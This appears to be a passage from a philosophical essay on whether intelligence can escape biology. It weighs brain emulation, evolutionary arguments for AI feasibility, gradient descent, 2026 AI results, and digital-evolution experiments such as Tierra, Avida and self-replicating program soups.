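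Octopuses are good evidence that intelligence can arise in brains with different structures. According to Shulman and Bostrom (2012) in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. They are weaker evidence that intelligence can arise in different materials, because octopuses also think with neurons.

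Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six basic operations that any adaptive system must perform, such as picking out what matters in its surroundings, judging it good or bad, and distinguishing itself from the rest of the world. Amoebas follow chemical gradients and adjust their metabolism to threats without any neurons, and Page concludes that adaptation requires no specific physical substrate. But this conclusion follows partly from Page's definitions, which describe each operation without specifying the mechanism that performs it. The biological examples are also all made of living cells. The claim that silicon could do the same is a prediction of the theory, which Page presents as a working hypothesis.

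The main objection to multiple realisation is that whether two things have the same function depends on how finely the function is described. A thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms and one with an electronic sensor can both have the function of turning on the heating below 18 degrees, but only the metal strip can have the function of bending by two millimetres. Human and octopus brains likewise have the same function only on a fairly coarse description, and the finer the description, the fewer materials can perform the function. Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that seeps through the surrounding tissue and changes how other cells behave, which no chip does. Copeland and Shagrir similarly argue that a Turing machine can calculate what a system of enzymes will produce from given inputs but can't perform the steps, because it can't bind a molecule.

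This objection seems to me too weak to refute the claim that intelligence can escape biology. Price's test of intelligence is control of the environment, which is about as coarse as a function can be. If the gas matters because it makes nearby neurons fire more or less readily, a program can track its concentration and adjust the simulated neurons accordingly. Even if some finer function needs that particular gas, the critic still has to show that control of the environment depends on that function. Experience is a harder case because nobody knows which description of the brain is relevant to it.

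### Copying a brain

Emulation offers a more direct route, since it requires no theory of what makes a brain intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word for a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and argues:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
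3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are obstacles such as nuclear war or a decision not to build the system. These generous definitions make the argument hard to refute but its conclusion modest.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and affect one another in lawful ways, as the parts of a heart or a kidney do. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine in this sense has to claim that something non-physical moves neurons. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, gives two reasons against this claim. First, a non-physical mind that moved a neuron would add energy or momentum from nowhere. Second, natural selection could have used such an influence only if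 it had regular effects on bodies, and physicists should have detected those effects by now. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for a kind that would stop anyone from emulating behaviour.

The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain has attracted more opposition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computational machine could reproduce human thought. Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can follow. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer, and that if brains use unusual physics, engineers could build devices that use it too. This is a good reply for artificial intelligence in general, but making it means giving up the claim that today's silicon chips are enough.

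Emulation also raises practical doubts. An emulator needs the strengths of 10¹⁴ or more synapses, the rules by which they change, and a way to tell which other details can be left out. Nobody has assembled all of this for a human brain. In 2010, Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2030, was too optimistic about emulation.

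Searle accepts that people could emulate a brain but denies that the result would have a mind. In his Chinese Room argument, he imagines answering questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand a word of them, so he concludes that running a program alone isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but in his own argument he stipulates, much as Price does, that intelligence is measured by behaviour. That is legitimate as long as nobody later uses the argument to show that a machine has experiences.

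Chalmers acknowledges a limitation of emulation that matters for Price. Improving an emulation makes it more faithful to the brain, not more intelligent. Copies could run faster or work in large groups, and researchers could experiment on them, but emulation alone takes machines only as far as human ability. An emulated brain would no longer be limited by the size of the skull or a 20-watt power supply, but it would keep the design that evolution gave it.

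### What a blind process achieved

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom, who treat this argument most carefully, find two versions of it.

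In one version, engineers repeat what evolution did by running artificial evolution on a fast enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the speed this would require. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model, as few as 1 if the model lumps neurons together, and perhaps 10¹⁰ with a very detailed one. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so simulating their whole history in one year would mean running up to a billion times faster than real time.

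Shulman and Bostrom put the requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The inputs they list seem to give a low end of about 10³⁴ instead.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of improvement at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap. Better chips have done little to change that conclusion. At the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, 10³¹ operations per second would take 7 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 40 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

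Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste, though. Natural selection favors intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the extra food and slower growth it requires. Much of the selection in Earth's history went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could save a great deal of computing, but they can't say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That range is too wide for the calculation to support a forecast.

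In the other version of the argument, the success of a blind search is a sign that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some means, not necessarily by repeating evolution. This avoids the computing estimate but requires evidence from outside evolution that engineers are good at finding such means. It also depends on intelligence having been reasonably easy to evolve, which is difficult to know.

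The fact that humans evolved may, by itself, be no evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, and they all live on planets where intelligence evolved. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if intelligence arose on most planets with life.

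Whether it is informative depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One person learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of all the observers who exist. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence already favours the outcome with more people, which makes tails 100 times likelier before she learns her room number. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally probable.

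Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved tells us nothing about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved. Under self-indication, the same fact is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would create vastly more observers. Someone who accepts self-indication, and whose other evidence favours the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find it objectionable to learn so much about biology from the mere fact that we exist.

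Intelligent animals outside the human line provide better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because humans could not be here asking the question unless their own ancestors had become intelligent. The same isn't true of crows and octopuses. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such abilities make it less likely that memory, learning or tool use was the improbable step. An improbable step could still have come earlier, such as the evolution of the first neurons, which all these animals inherited, or later, between crow-level and human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but that it rules out enough of the possible difficulties to somewhat raise confidence that AI is feasible.

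The observer problem is less serious than it first appears, because engineers can study brains that already exist. Even if the evolution of neurons took extraordinary luck, computer scientists didn't need to repeat it; they took the idea from biology and made simplified artificial versions. The luck could still matter if real neurons do something important that the simplified versions leave out, but whether they do depends on how brains work, not on how many planets evolve them.

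### Search without a population

Chalmers listed four ways to reach human-level AI: direct programming, emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning. Machine learning has produced today's leading systems, mostly by gradient descent, which searches very differently from natural selection.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of its weights. The trainers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If *L* is the loss, *w* a weight and *η* a small step size, each update is

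*w* → *w* − *η* (d*L*/d*w*).

A network with one weight, which multiplies its input by *w*, can learn to turn 2 into 6. The loss is (2*w* − 6)², whose slope is 8*w* − 24. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. After more steps, *w* settles close to the correct value of 3 without anyone having to specify it.

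A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, too many to test a change to each one separately. An algorithm called backpropagation instead works backwards from the error through the network's layers. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, for all the weights at once, using a few times the computation needed to run the network. Each trial in natural selection provides far less information. An animal's survival or death doesn't show which of its genes were responsible or how they should change, so selection needs many animals and many generations to sort good variants from bad.

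Gradient descent needs only one network, which it changes in place. The network has no parents or offspring and doesn't compete to reproduce. Language models first learn this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train them further on problems, strengthening whatever made successful attempts more likely. Whether the wider process of developing and selling AI amounts to evolution is a separate question.

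Unlike evolution, the method requires somebody to choose a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, because otherwise there is no slope to follow. Language models also learn from an enormous stock of human writing, so engineers began with the recorded results of billions of evolved minds, which evolution did not have. This makes Moravec's comparison less exact, because the builders of the first aeroplanes had no recorded flights to learn from. But it explains how engineers got so far without anything like 10³¹ operations per second.

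### The record in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had been unable to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, produced by an internal AI system. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the model's prose. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

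Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". Still, the proof is hard to reconcile with the view that machines only repeat what people already know, because the question was still open. It supports some arguments for the escape claim more than others. OpenAI's system was not built by emulating a brain, so its success is no evidence that anyone can emulate one. The proof does support multiple realisation on a coarse description, since proving a hard theorem no longer requires living tissue. The argument from evolution lacked independent evidence that engineers are good at finding ways to produce intelligent behaviour, and the proof provides some.

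However, mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its problems are stated exactly and a computer can check whether a proof is complete and correct. Epoch AI has tested models on work without these advantages. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks from the group's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

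A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be their most serious failing, because a model that can't recognise better work will have trouble improving without an outside check, and fields other than mathematics and programming often have nothing like Lean to provide one.

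This limit is not fixed, since Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, after AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho. The tests do show how poorly one ability predicts another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a smaller split of the same kind, in which GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software. Price's claim is about control over an open range of situations, where choosing a good problem and noticing what matters in the results probably help more than proving another theorem.

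Results like these measure what a machine can do. They don't show whether it has goals of its own, because people chose the Navier–Stokes problem and decided what would count as solving it. The agents presumably pursued many smaller aims along the way, such as proving one inequality in order to reach another, but a system can do that entirely in service of an aim somebody else supplied. The results don't show whether a machine has experiences either. Lean checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, so it would pass the same proof whether or not its author felt anything. Searle could accept every theorem of 2026 and still deny that a machine had understood any of them. But proof that machines feel nothing would not identify any task they can't do.

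## Whether only living things undergo cumulative adaptive evolution

In January 2013, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* wrote that Price was "probably wrong" about intelligence escaping the constraints of biology, because "machine intelligence will be biological". The commenter considered Siri, Google and Watson already biological, and did not dispute anything that machines might do. On this view, non-biological things are rocks and stars, to which the idea of cumulative adaptive evolution does not apply.

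Other readers downvoted the comment to −4. But many people find it natural to assume, as the comment does, that whatever undergoes cumulative adaptive evolution is alive. This premise leads to opposite conclusions about AI depending on which other premises someone adds.

### One premise, two conclusions

The commenter adds that machines evolve and concludes that they are alive. Tim Tyler, in *Misunderstood Memetics*, reasons the same way about human culture. He defines biology as the study of life and evolution as change in the heritable traits of a population, which doesn't require traits to pass through DNA. He therefore counts cultural evolution as part of biological evolution. He also thinks it useful to regard the Linux operating system as alive, because people can then ask what its parasites are and whether it has an immune system.

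Someone else could add that machines are not alive, and conclude that they can't evolve. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence*, argues along these lines. An intelligent system needs goals, and in a purposeless universe goals can arise only in living systems, through natural selection, because systems that aim to survive and reproduce tend to leave more systems like themselves. Computers are not alive, so they have no goals of their own and are not intelligent by default. (The post allows that a living system might be made of something other than flesh, so its conclusion is about computers as they are.)

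If evolving things are alive by definition, AI can become as capable as Price feared, and Price was wrong only to call it nonbiological. Tyler expects engineered organisms to outdo evolved ones and replace most of them, and considers it a fantasy that unmodified humans will persist. If it is instead a fact about the world that only organisms evolve, machines lack the process that produced brains and may never gain the abilities it gave them. A definition can't support this more comforting conclusion, because choosing how to use the word "alive" doesn't show what machines can't do.

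### Is whatever evolves alive?

NASA's working definition of life requires both Darwinian evolution and a self-sustaining chemical system. IAI's *Life doesn't have to be biological* links this definition to experiments on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that may have been the first genetic material. RNA molecules can copy themselves and evolve in a test tube under controlled conditions. Researchers looking for the first life on Earth had good reason to write "chemical", but the word excludes computer programs by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether programs can evolve.

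The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) give a longer list of criteria in *Artificial Life*. They associate life with a pattern that outlasts its atoms, reproduction, a stored description of itself, a metabolism, responses to its surroundings, parts that depend on one another, stability under small disturbances, and the ability to evolve. They test computer viruses against this list. A computer virus copies itself from machine to machine, carries its own description, and uses the computer's energy, much as a biological virus uses a cell's. It does worse on stability and evolution, because random changes to its code nearly always break it and viruses improve mainly when programmers rewrite them.

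Farmer and Belin conclude that computer viruses are not fully alive, and suggest that life is a matter of degree. Siri is less alive than a computer virus by their list of life's properties. It responds to its surroundings and uses energy, but Apple's engineers copy and change it. On this view, the commenter is wrong to draw a sharp line between Siri and rocks. Farmer and Belin did expect true artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years, between 2040 and 2090.

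The essay *What is life at last* rejects the rule that anything that evolves is alive, because ideas evolve yet have no metabolism. The philosopher Mark Bedau reports that some founders of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to study life, thought their best programs were genuinely alive, while the theorist Howard Pattee denied that a computer simulation could be.

Another participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that none of this is relevant to Price's essay, because Price was not using "biological" in the commenter's sense. The essay's phrase, quoted in the same thread, is "designed nonbiological technologies, operating under entirely different constraints".

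Part of the objection survives when the word is dropped. Price listed evolution's starting point among the constraints on the brain, and that limit comes from the process, not the material. A lineage that improves by selection can only take steps that work at the time. If machines improved only in this way, they too would be stuck with early accidents, whatever they were made of. But Tyler does not think machines will be limited in this way. Engineers can make deliberate changes, combine ideas from unrelated sources in a single generation, and test a design in simulation before building it. In Tyler's account, these tools add to everything natural selection can do. Tyler's account, the most developed defence of the view that machines are biological, therefore agrees with Price about this constraint.

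### What cumulative selection requires

Whether only organisms evolve depends on what evolution requires. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in a form that biologists still generally accept. Individuals in a population must vary, they must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

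Anything that makes imperfect copies of itself could meet Lewontin's conditions, whether or not it is alive. *Universal Darwinism* (2012) quotes a passage from *The Descent of Man* in which Darwin calls the survival of favoured words natural selection. But the conditions do require a population and some form of reproduction.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter, drops both requirements. In his account, any system whose features can take different values undergoes cumulative selection if those features vary randomly over time (variation), some of its states last longer than others (differential persistence), and its present state is about as persistent as its recent ones (memory). Changes that make the state more durable last longer than changes that make it less durable, so the system tends to move towards durable states.

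Natural selection in a population is a special case. Suppose that a share *p* of a finch population has long beaks, which give a reproductive advantage *s*. When selection is weak, the share changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *sp*(1 − *p*).

With an advantage of 10%, long beaks spread from 50% to 51% of the population in 0.4 generations, but they take 7 generations to go from 98% to 99%. The population therefore spends less time in mixed states than in states where nearly every bird has a long beak. The fit with Arthur's scheme is imperfect because the equation is symmetrical, so going from 1% to 2% also takes 7 generations. A useful new variant at first makes the state of the population less durable, and only later makes it more durable.

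Arthur's main example needs no population. It is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* that the biologist Richard Dawkins used for the same purpose. There are 26²³, or about 3.5 × 10³², combinations, so someone who spins every wheel once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

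If each wheel instead stays in place once it shows the right letter, and the letters have to come right one at a time from left to right, each letter takes 26 spins on average and the whole phrase takes 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or about ten minutes. If the letters can come right in any order, the phrase takes only about a minute and a half. Using more locks can't make up for the lack of accumulation, since a billion locks spun at random a billion times each would be expected to find a phrase of only about 12 letters.

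The lock rewards every correct letter, which makes the search easier than it is in nature. Cumulative selection is fast only where useful intermediate steps lead to the goal. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time is trivial if any string is allowed in between, but it is harder if each step must be a real word, and for some pairs of words no path exists.

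Cumulative adaptive evolution also needs reliable memory. If each correct wheel on a 23-letter lock had a one in ten chance of being spun again every second, a lock with 22 letters right would keep all of them through the next second only about 11% of the time. It would lose correct letters faster than it found the last one.

### Sieves, ecosystems and neural networks

When granite on a shore breaks down into sand, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the harder quartz remains. This resembles selection for durable grains. Arthur compares it to pouring beads through a stack of increasingly fine meshes. The process filters what was there at the start but generates nothing new, so it can never build on its own results.

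| System | New variation keeps arising | Some states last longer | Each state builds on the last | Cumulative selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathering granite | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lock with every wheel spun afresh | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lock that keeps correct letters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral mutations spreading by chance | yes | no | yes | no |
| The genes of one fruit fly | no | yes | yes | no |
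| A population of finches | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An ecosystem that receives migrants | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The distinction helps the LessWrong commenter, whose examples of rocks and stars are more open to dispute than they seem. Carnegie Science's *Scientists and philosophers join forces to study concept of evolution* announced a proposed law of nature under which living and nonliving systems alike evolve when they keep producing new arrangements of their parts and only those that function well survive. Its proponents apply it to stars and minerals. *Natural selection beyond life* describes a workshop that spent three days debating whether nonliving physical systems can undergo natural selection. Arthur's conditions, which don't mention life, give a reason to treat a weathering rock differently from a finch.

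These conditions are useless as a definition of life, though, because the lock meets them and nobody thinks it is alive. An ecosystem meets them too. Each new species that arrives on an island changes the community a little, some communities resist disturbance better than others, and most arrivals leave the rest of the community nearly as it was. Arthur also discusses the whole Earth, whose reflectivity might settle at values that suit life because other values don't last. Some people do describe ecosystems as living things, and Farmer and Belin were open to the idea. But an ecosystem has no parents or offspring, and even if it counted as alive, the definition would still wrongly include the lock.

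The same definition leaves out things that are clearly alive. A single fruit fly keeps the genes it was born with, so its genome undergoes no cumulative selection during its life. Evolution happens to lineages, while "alive" usually describes individuals, so even if every future machine belonged to an evolving line, that wouldn't show that any particular machine was alive. Arthur can accept this, because the theory is meant to explain how complex adaptations arise, not what life is.

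The argument is weaker for neural networks. Arthur counts the usual form of gradient descent as cumulative selection. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, which makes the changes partly random. The changes are large when the network is far from a good solution, so it leaves bad states quickly, while the small step size keeps each state close to the previous one. Arthur acknowledges that the changes are not purely random, because the slope of the loss biases them, but argues that breeding is also biased and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions.

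Breeders, however, produce many variants and discard most of them, whereas gradient descent can reach the right answer without randomness or rejected attempts. Without randomness, Arthur's first condition is not met, yet the learning still occurs, which suggests that selection does not cause it. Gabora (2013) makes a related point in a dispute about cultural evolution: a bias in how variants arise can change a population at once, while selection takes generations, so when the bias is strong, little of the change is due to selection.

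Arthur includes the example mostly to stimulate ideas. The label matters less than the fact that a nonliving network acquires intricate, well-fitted structure step by step, keeping what it gained earlier. Anyone who argues that machines can't be intelligent because they can't evolve has to explain why this other kind of accumulation isn't enough.

### Evolution inside computers

People have been trying to make programs evolve almost since the first electronic computers. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled the memory of a machine at Princeton with numbers that copied themselves to nearby positions according to simple rules, and he saw groups of them become dependent on one another. His first account, published in Italian in 1954, appeared in English only in October 2026, in a translation by Tim Taylor and a colleague.

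The ecologist Tom Ray produced a more famous example in about 1990. In his system, Tierra, short programs shared a block of computer memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that could copy itself, and he allowed errors in the copies. Once the memory was full, a routine Ray called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest, to make room.

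Ray did not specify what the programs in Tierra should become. Shorter programs finished copying themselves sooner, and within hours he found a 45-instruction parasite that had lost its own copying code and ran its neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that made the parasites copy them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that Tierra's programs diversified into parasitic and symbiotic forms, although *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as limited but interesting.

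Lewontin's conditions all hold in Tierra. Pattee's objection to simulations carries little weight here. Although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a program in Tierra that copies itself does produce a second program in the computer's memory. The copying and the copying errors are physical events in a chip, and the shortage of space is a physical limit of that chip. So either these programs are organisms, or it is false that only organisms undergo natural selection.

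Tierra's parasites evolved largely by losing code. Avida, a successor to Tierra, let researchers test whether digital selection can build something complicated. Programs in Avida earn extra processor time by performing calculations. In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and three colleagues started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but do no logic. They rewarded nine logical functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. The programs' only basic logical operation was NAND, and performing EQU requires at least five NAND operations.

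EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In 50 more populations, EQU earned the same reward but the eight simpler functions earned nothing, and EQU never evolved. As in the HEAD and TAIL example, the complicated function evolved through simpler ones that were rewarded at the time. No single intermediate was essential, and some initially harmful mutations turned out to be steps towards EQU.

The experiment is strong evidence that cumulative selection can produce complex adaptations in things that are not alive by most definitions. The solutions evolved, but Lenski and colleagues wrote the ancestor, chose the nine functions and set the rewards that made simpler functions steps toward more complex ones.

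### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether such a program could arise from random code. They adapted a very simple programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible values of a byte are instructions, and filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each.

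In each round the computer joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program, and split it in two again. Programs and data shared the same tape, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal, gave no rewards, and neither added nor removed programs. For a long time very little happened. Then, in 40% of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partners appeared and took over the population within 16,000 rounds. In one example each copy came out reversed, but it still worked because the working code read the same backwards as forwards.

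The researchers also got replicators from the instruction set of the Z80, a real 1970s microprocessor. They got none from SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer.

Their explanation was that programs mostly became replicators by modifying themselves and one another, not through lucky initial conditions or mutation. Two years later, members of the same team largely undermined this explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, rather than after it has taken over. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, only about six times as many. When the researchers drew half of the bytes from the instructions, random sampling needed just 450,000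 programs, and one further adjustment reduced that to 94,000.

Sampling whole programs afresh changes much more at each step than the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried making small mutations. With the best mix of byte values, changing one byte in 200 still found a replicator after 1.9 million programs. But when every byte value was equally likely, changing one byte in 100 took 440 million programs, nearly 90 times as many as the interacting soup needed. The successful versions relied on the researchers' knowledge of which bytes do something. The soup had to find a useful mix by itself, which is an achievement, though a smaller one than inventing replication by building it step by step.

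Luck was enough to produce the first replicator because most of its 64 bytes could be almost anything. By a rough calculation, one success in 29 million is about as improbable as hitting three particular bytes at random, since 256³ is about 17 million. Each further byte that had to be exactly right would multiply the wait by 256, which may be why nobody has seen a replicator arise in SUBLEQ. In Arthur's terms, the first replicator was not a complex adaptation, because a random search could find it in reasonable time.

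Interaction did matter for whether replicators spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building longer strings out of pieces that earlier programs had copied, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. A program that mutates alone can become a replicator, but without other programs to overwrite, it cannot spread, so there is no competition.

Together, the experiments show that Darwinian competition can begin in a computer without a living or hand-written ancestor. People still supplied the machine, the electricity and the rules of the language, but chemists also supply much of what RNA needs in a test tube, and few would deny that the RNA evolves.

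### Does selection need organisms?

The philosopher Denis Walsh and the biologist Johannes Jaeger would say that these experiments start from the usual but mistaken picture of evolution, in which genes or programs vary, an environment sorts them, and adaptation results. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Walsh argues that selection is the combined effect of what individual organisms do as they struggle to live, rather than a force that acts on passive variants, and that adaptation depends on organisms' ability to make the best of whatever happens to them.

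In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that was born without usable front legs and learned to hop on its hind legs. When he dissected it after its death, he found that its bones and muscles had changed shape to suit this way of moving. The goat's development had made these changes without any new gene for walking upright. In a wild population, selection could have acted only after development had produced a workable body. When a computer program mutates at random, no such process adjusts the rest of the program to the change.

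Jaeger goes further, building on the philosopher James Griesemer's work on reproduction to argue that the basic unit of evolution is a whole life cycle, not a molecule or string that gets copied. An organism passes on a working, self-maintaining organisation along with its genes. He concludes that anything able to evolve must be an agent or contain agents among its parts. On this view, Tierra's programs are like text in a photocopier, because the machinery that copies them lies outside them and never changes.

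Walsh and Jaeger are probably right that organisms contribute more to evolution than the bare list of conditions suggests, but that doesn't show that selection is impossible without them. Tierra's parasites appeared, spread and provoked resistance, and anyone who denies that this was selection has to explain what else it was. Jaeger could answer that Tierra does contain agents, the people who keep the computer running, but then any machine that people use would meet the requirement. And EQU evolved in programs that did nothing to repair or reorganise themselves after a mutation.

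The view is more persuasive as an explanation of what digital evolution lacks. Life keeps producing new kinds of organisms. If that depends on organisms that remake themselves, we should expect programs to evolve for a while and then stop, and this is roughly what happens.

### Why digital runs stall

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptations. Life on Earth seems to have done so for nearly four billion years. Tierra produced its parasites early, and after that the novelties became fewer and smaller. Ray later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping for something like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, but none occurred. In 1998 Bedau and two other researchers compared artificial systems with the fossil record, using statistics that track how many new components persist and for how long. They found that adaptive activity kept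 growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems.

Arthur's lock suggests one cause. When all 23 letters are wrong, the chance that at least one comes right in the next second is 59%. When only one is wrong, the chance is 4%, and once that letter is right the search is over. Any search with a fixed goal slows down and ends, whether or not the searcher is alive. Avida's programs had nine functions to discover, and selection would not have favored a tenth. Life avoids this because organisms are part of one another's environment. Trees created a habitat for climbing animals, which in turn became a habitat for parasites. Tierra had a little of this, because its hosts and parasites changed what the other needed to succeed, but it offered few other ways to survive.

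Fixed rules may be another limit on what programs can evolve. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' programs run under a fixed interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, so no mutation can add an instruction. Barricelli, by contrast, treated the rules of interaction as something to vary. This objection is close to Jaeger's complaint about the photocopier, but it could be addressed without an organism, by making more of the rules subject to mutation.

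The digital runs may also have stalled because they were too small. The soup of random programs occupies about eight megabytes, while the Earth holds roughly 10³⁰ microbes. Nobody knows whether a much larger digital world with better rules would keep evolving new adaptations, so the stalled runs don't yet show that cumulative adaptive evolution requires living things.

In 2019 researchers at Uber replaced the fixed goal with changing ones. Their system, POET, evolves obstacle courses at the same time as the simulated walkers that cross them. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tries walkers from one course on the others. Because POET's walkers had learned useful skills on other courses, they mastered some courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not. POET would still eventually run out of new challenges,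 since its courses consisted of a few kinds of stumps, gaps and rough ground.

Language models allow artificial evolution to work with programs that are not limited to a handful of parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to generate changes to a program, scores the results, and uses the best programs as the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The variation is far from random, since the models have learned from a great deal of human code, and people choose how the programs are scored. But improvements still accumulate from one round to the next.

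Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) have also proposed a definition of open-endedness that does not mention organisms. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Novel means that, however much the observer has seen, later products become harder and harder to predict. Learnable means that seeing more of the history makes any given product easier to predict. A television showing static is unpredictable, but the viewer learns nothing from it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, keeps surprising people, but only within Go. Anyone who thinks open-endedness is a property of nature will object that this definition depends on the observer, but researchers can apply it to a machine without first deciding whether the machine is alive.

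Price's prediction requires machines to become able to control an environment as well as people do, but it doesn't require a digital world that keeps inventing forever on its own. A process that eventually stalls can still get a long way first, and people can extend it by adding new tasks, as they could have done once Avida's programs could perform all nine functions.

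## Whether AI systems are evolving or being bred

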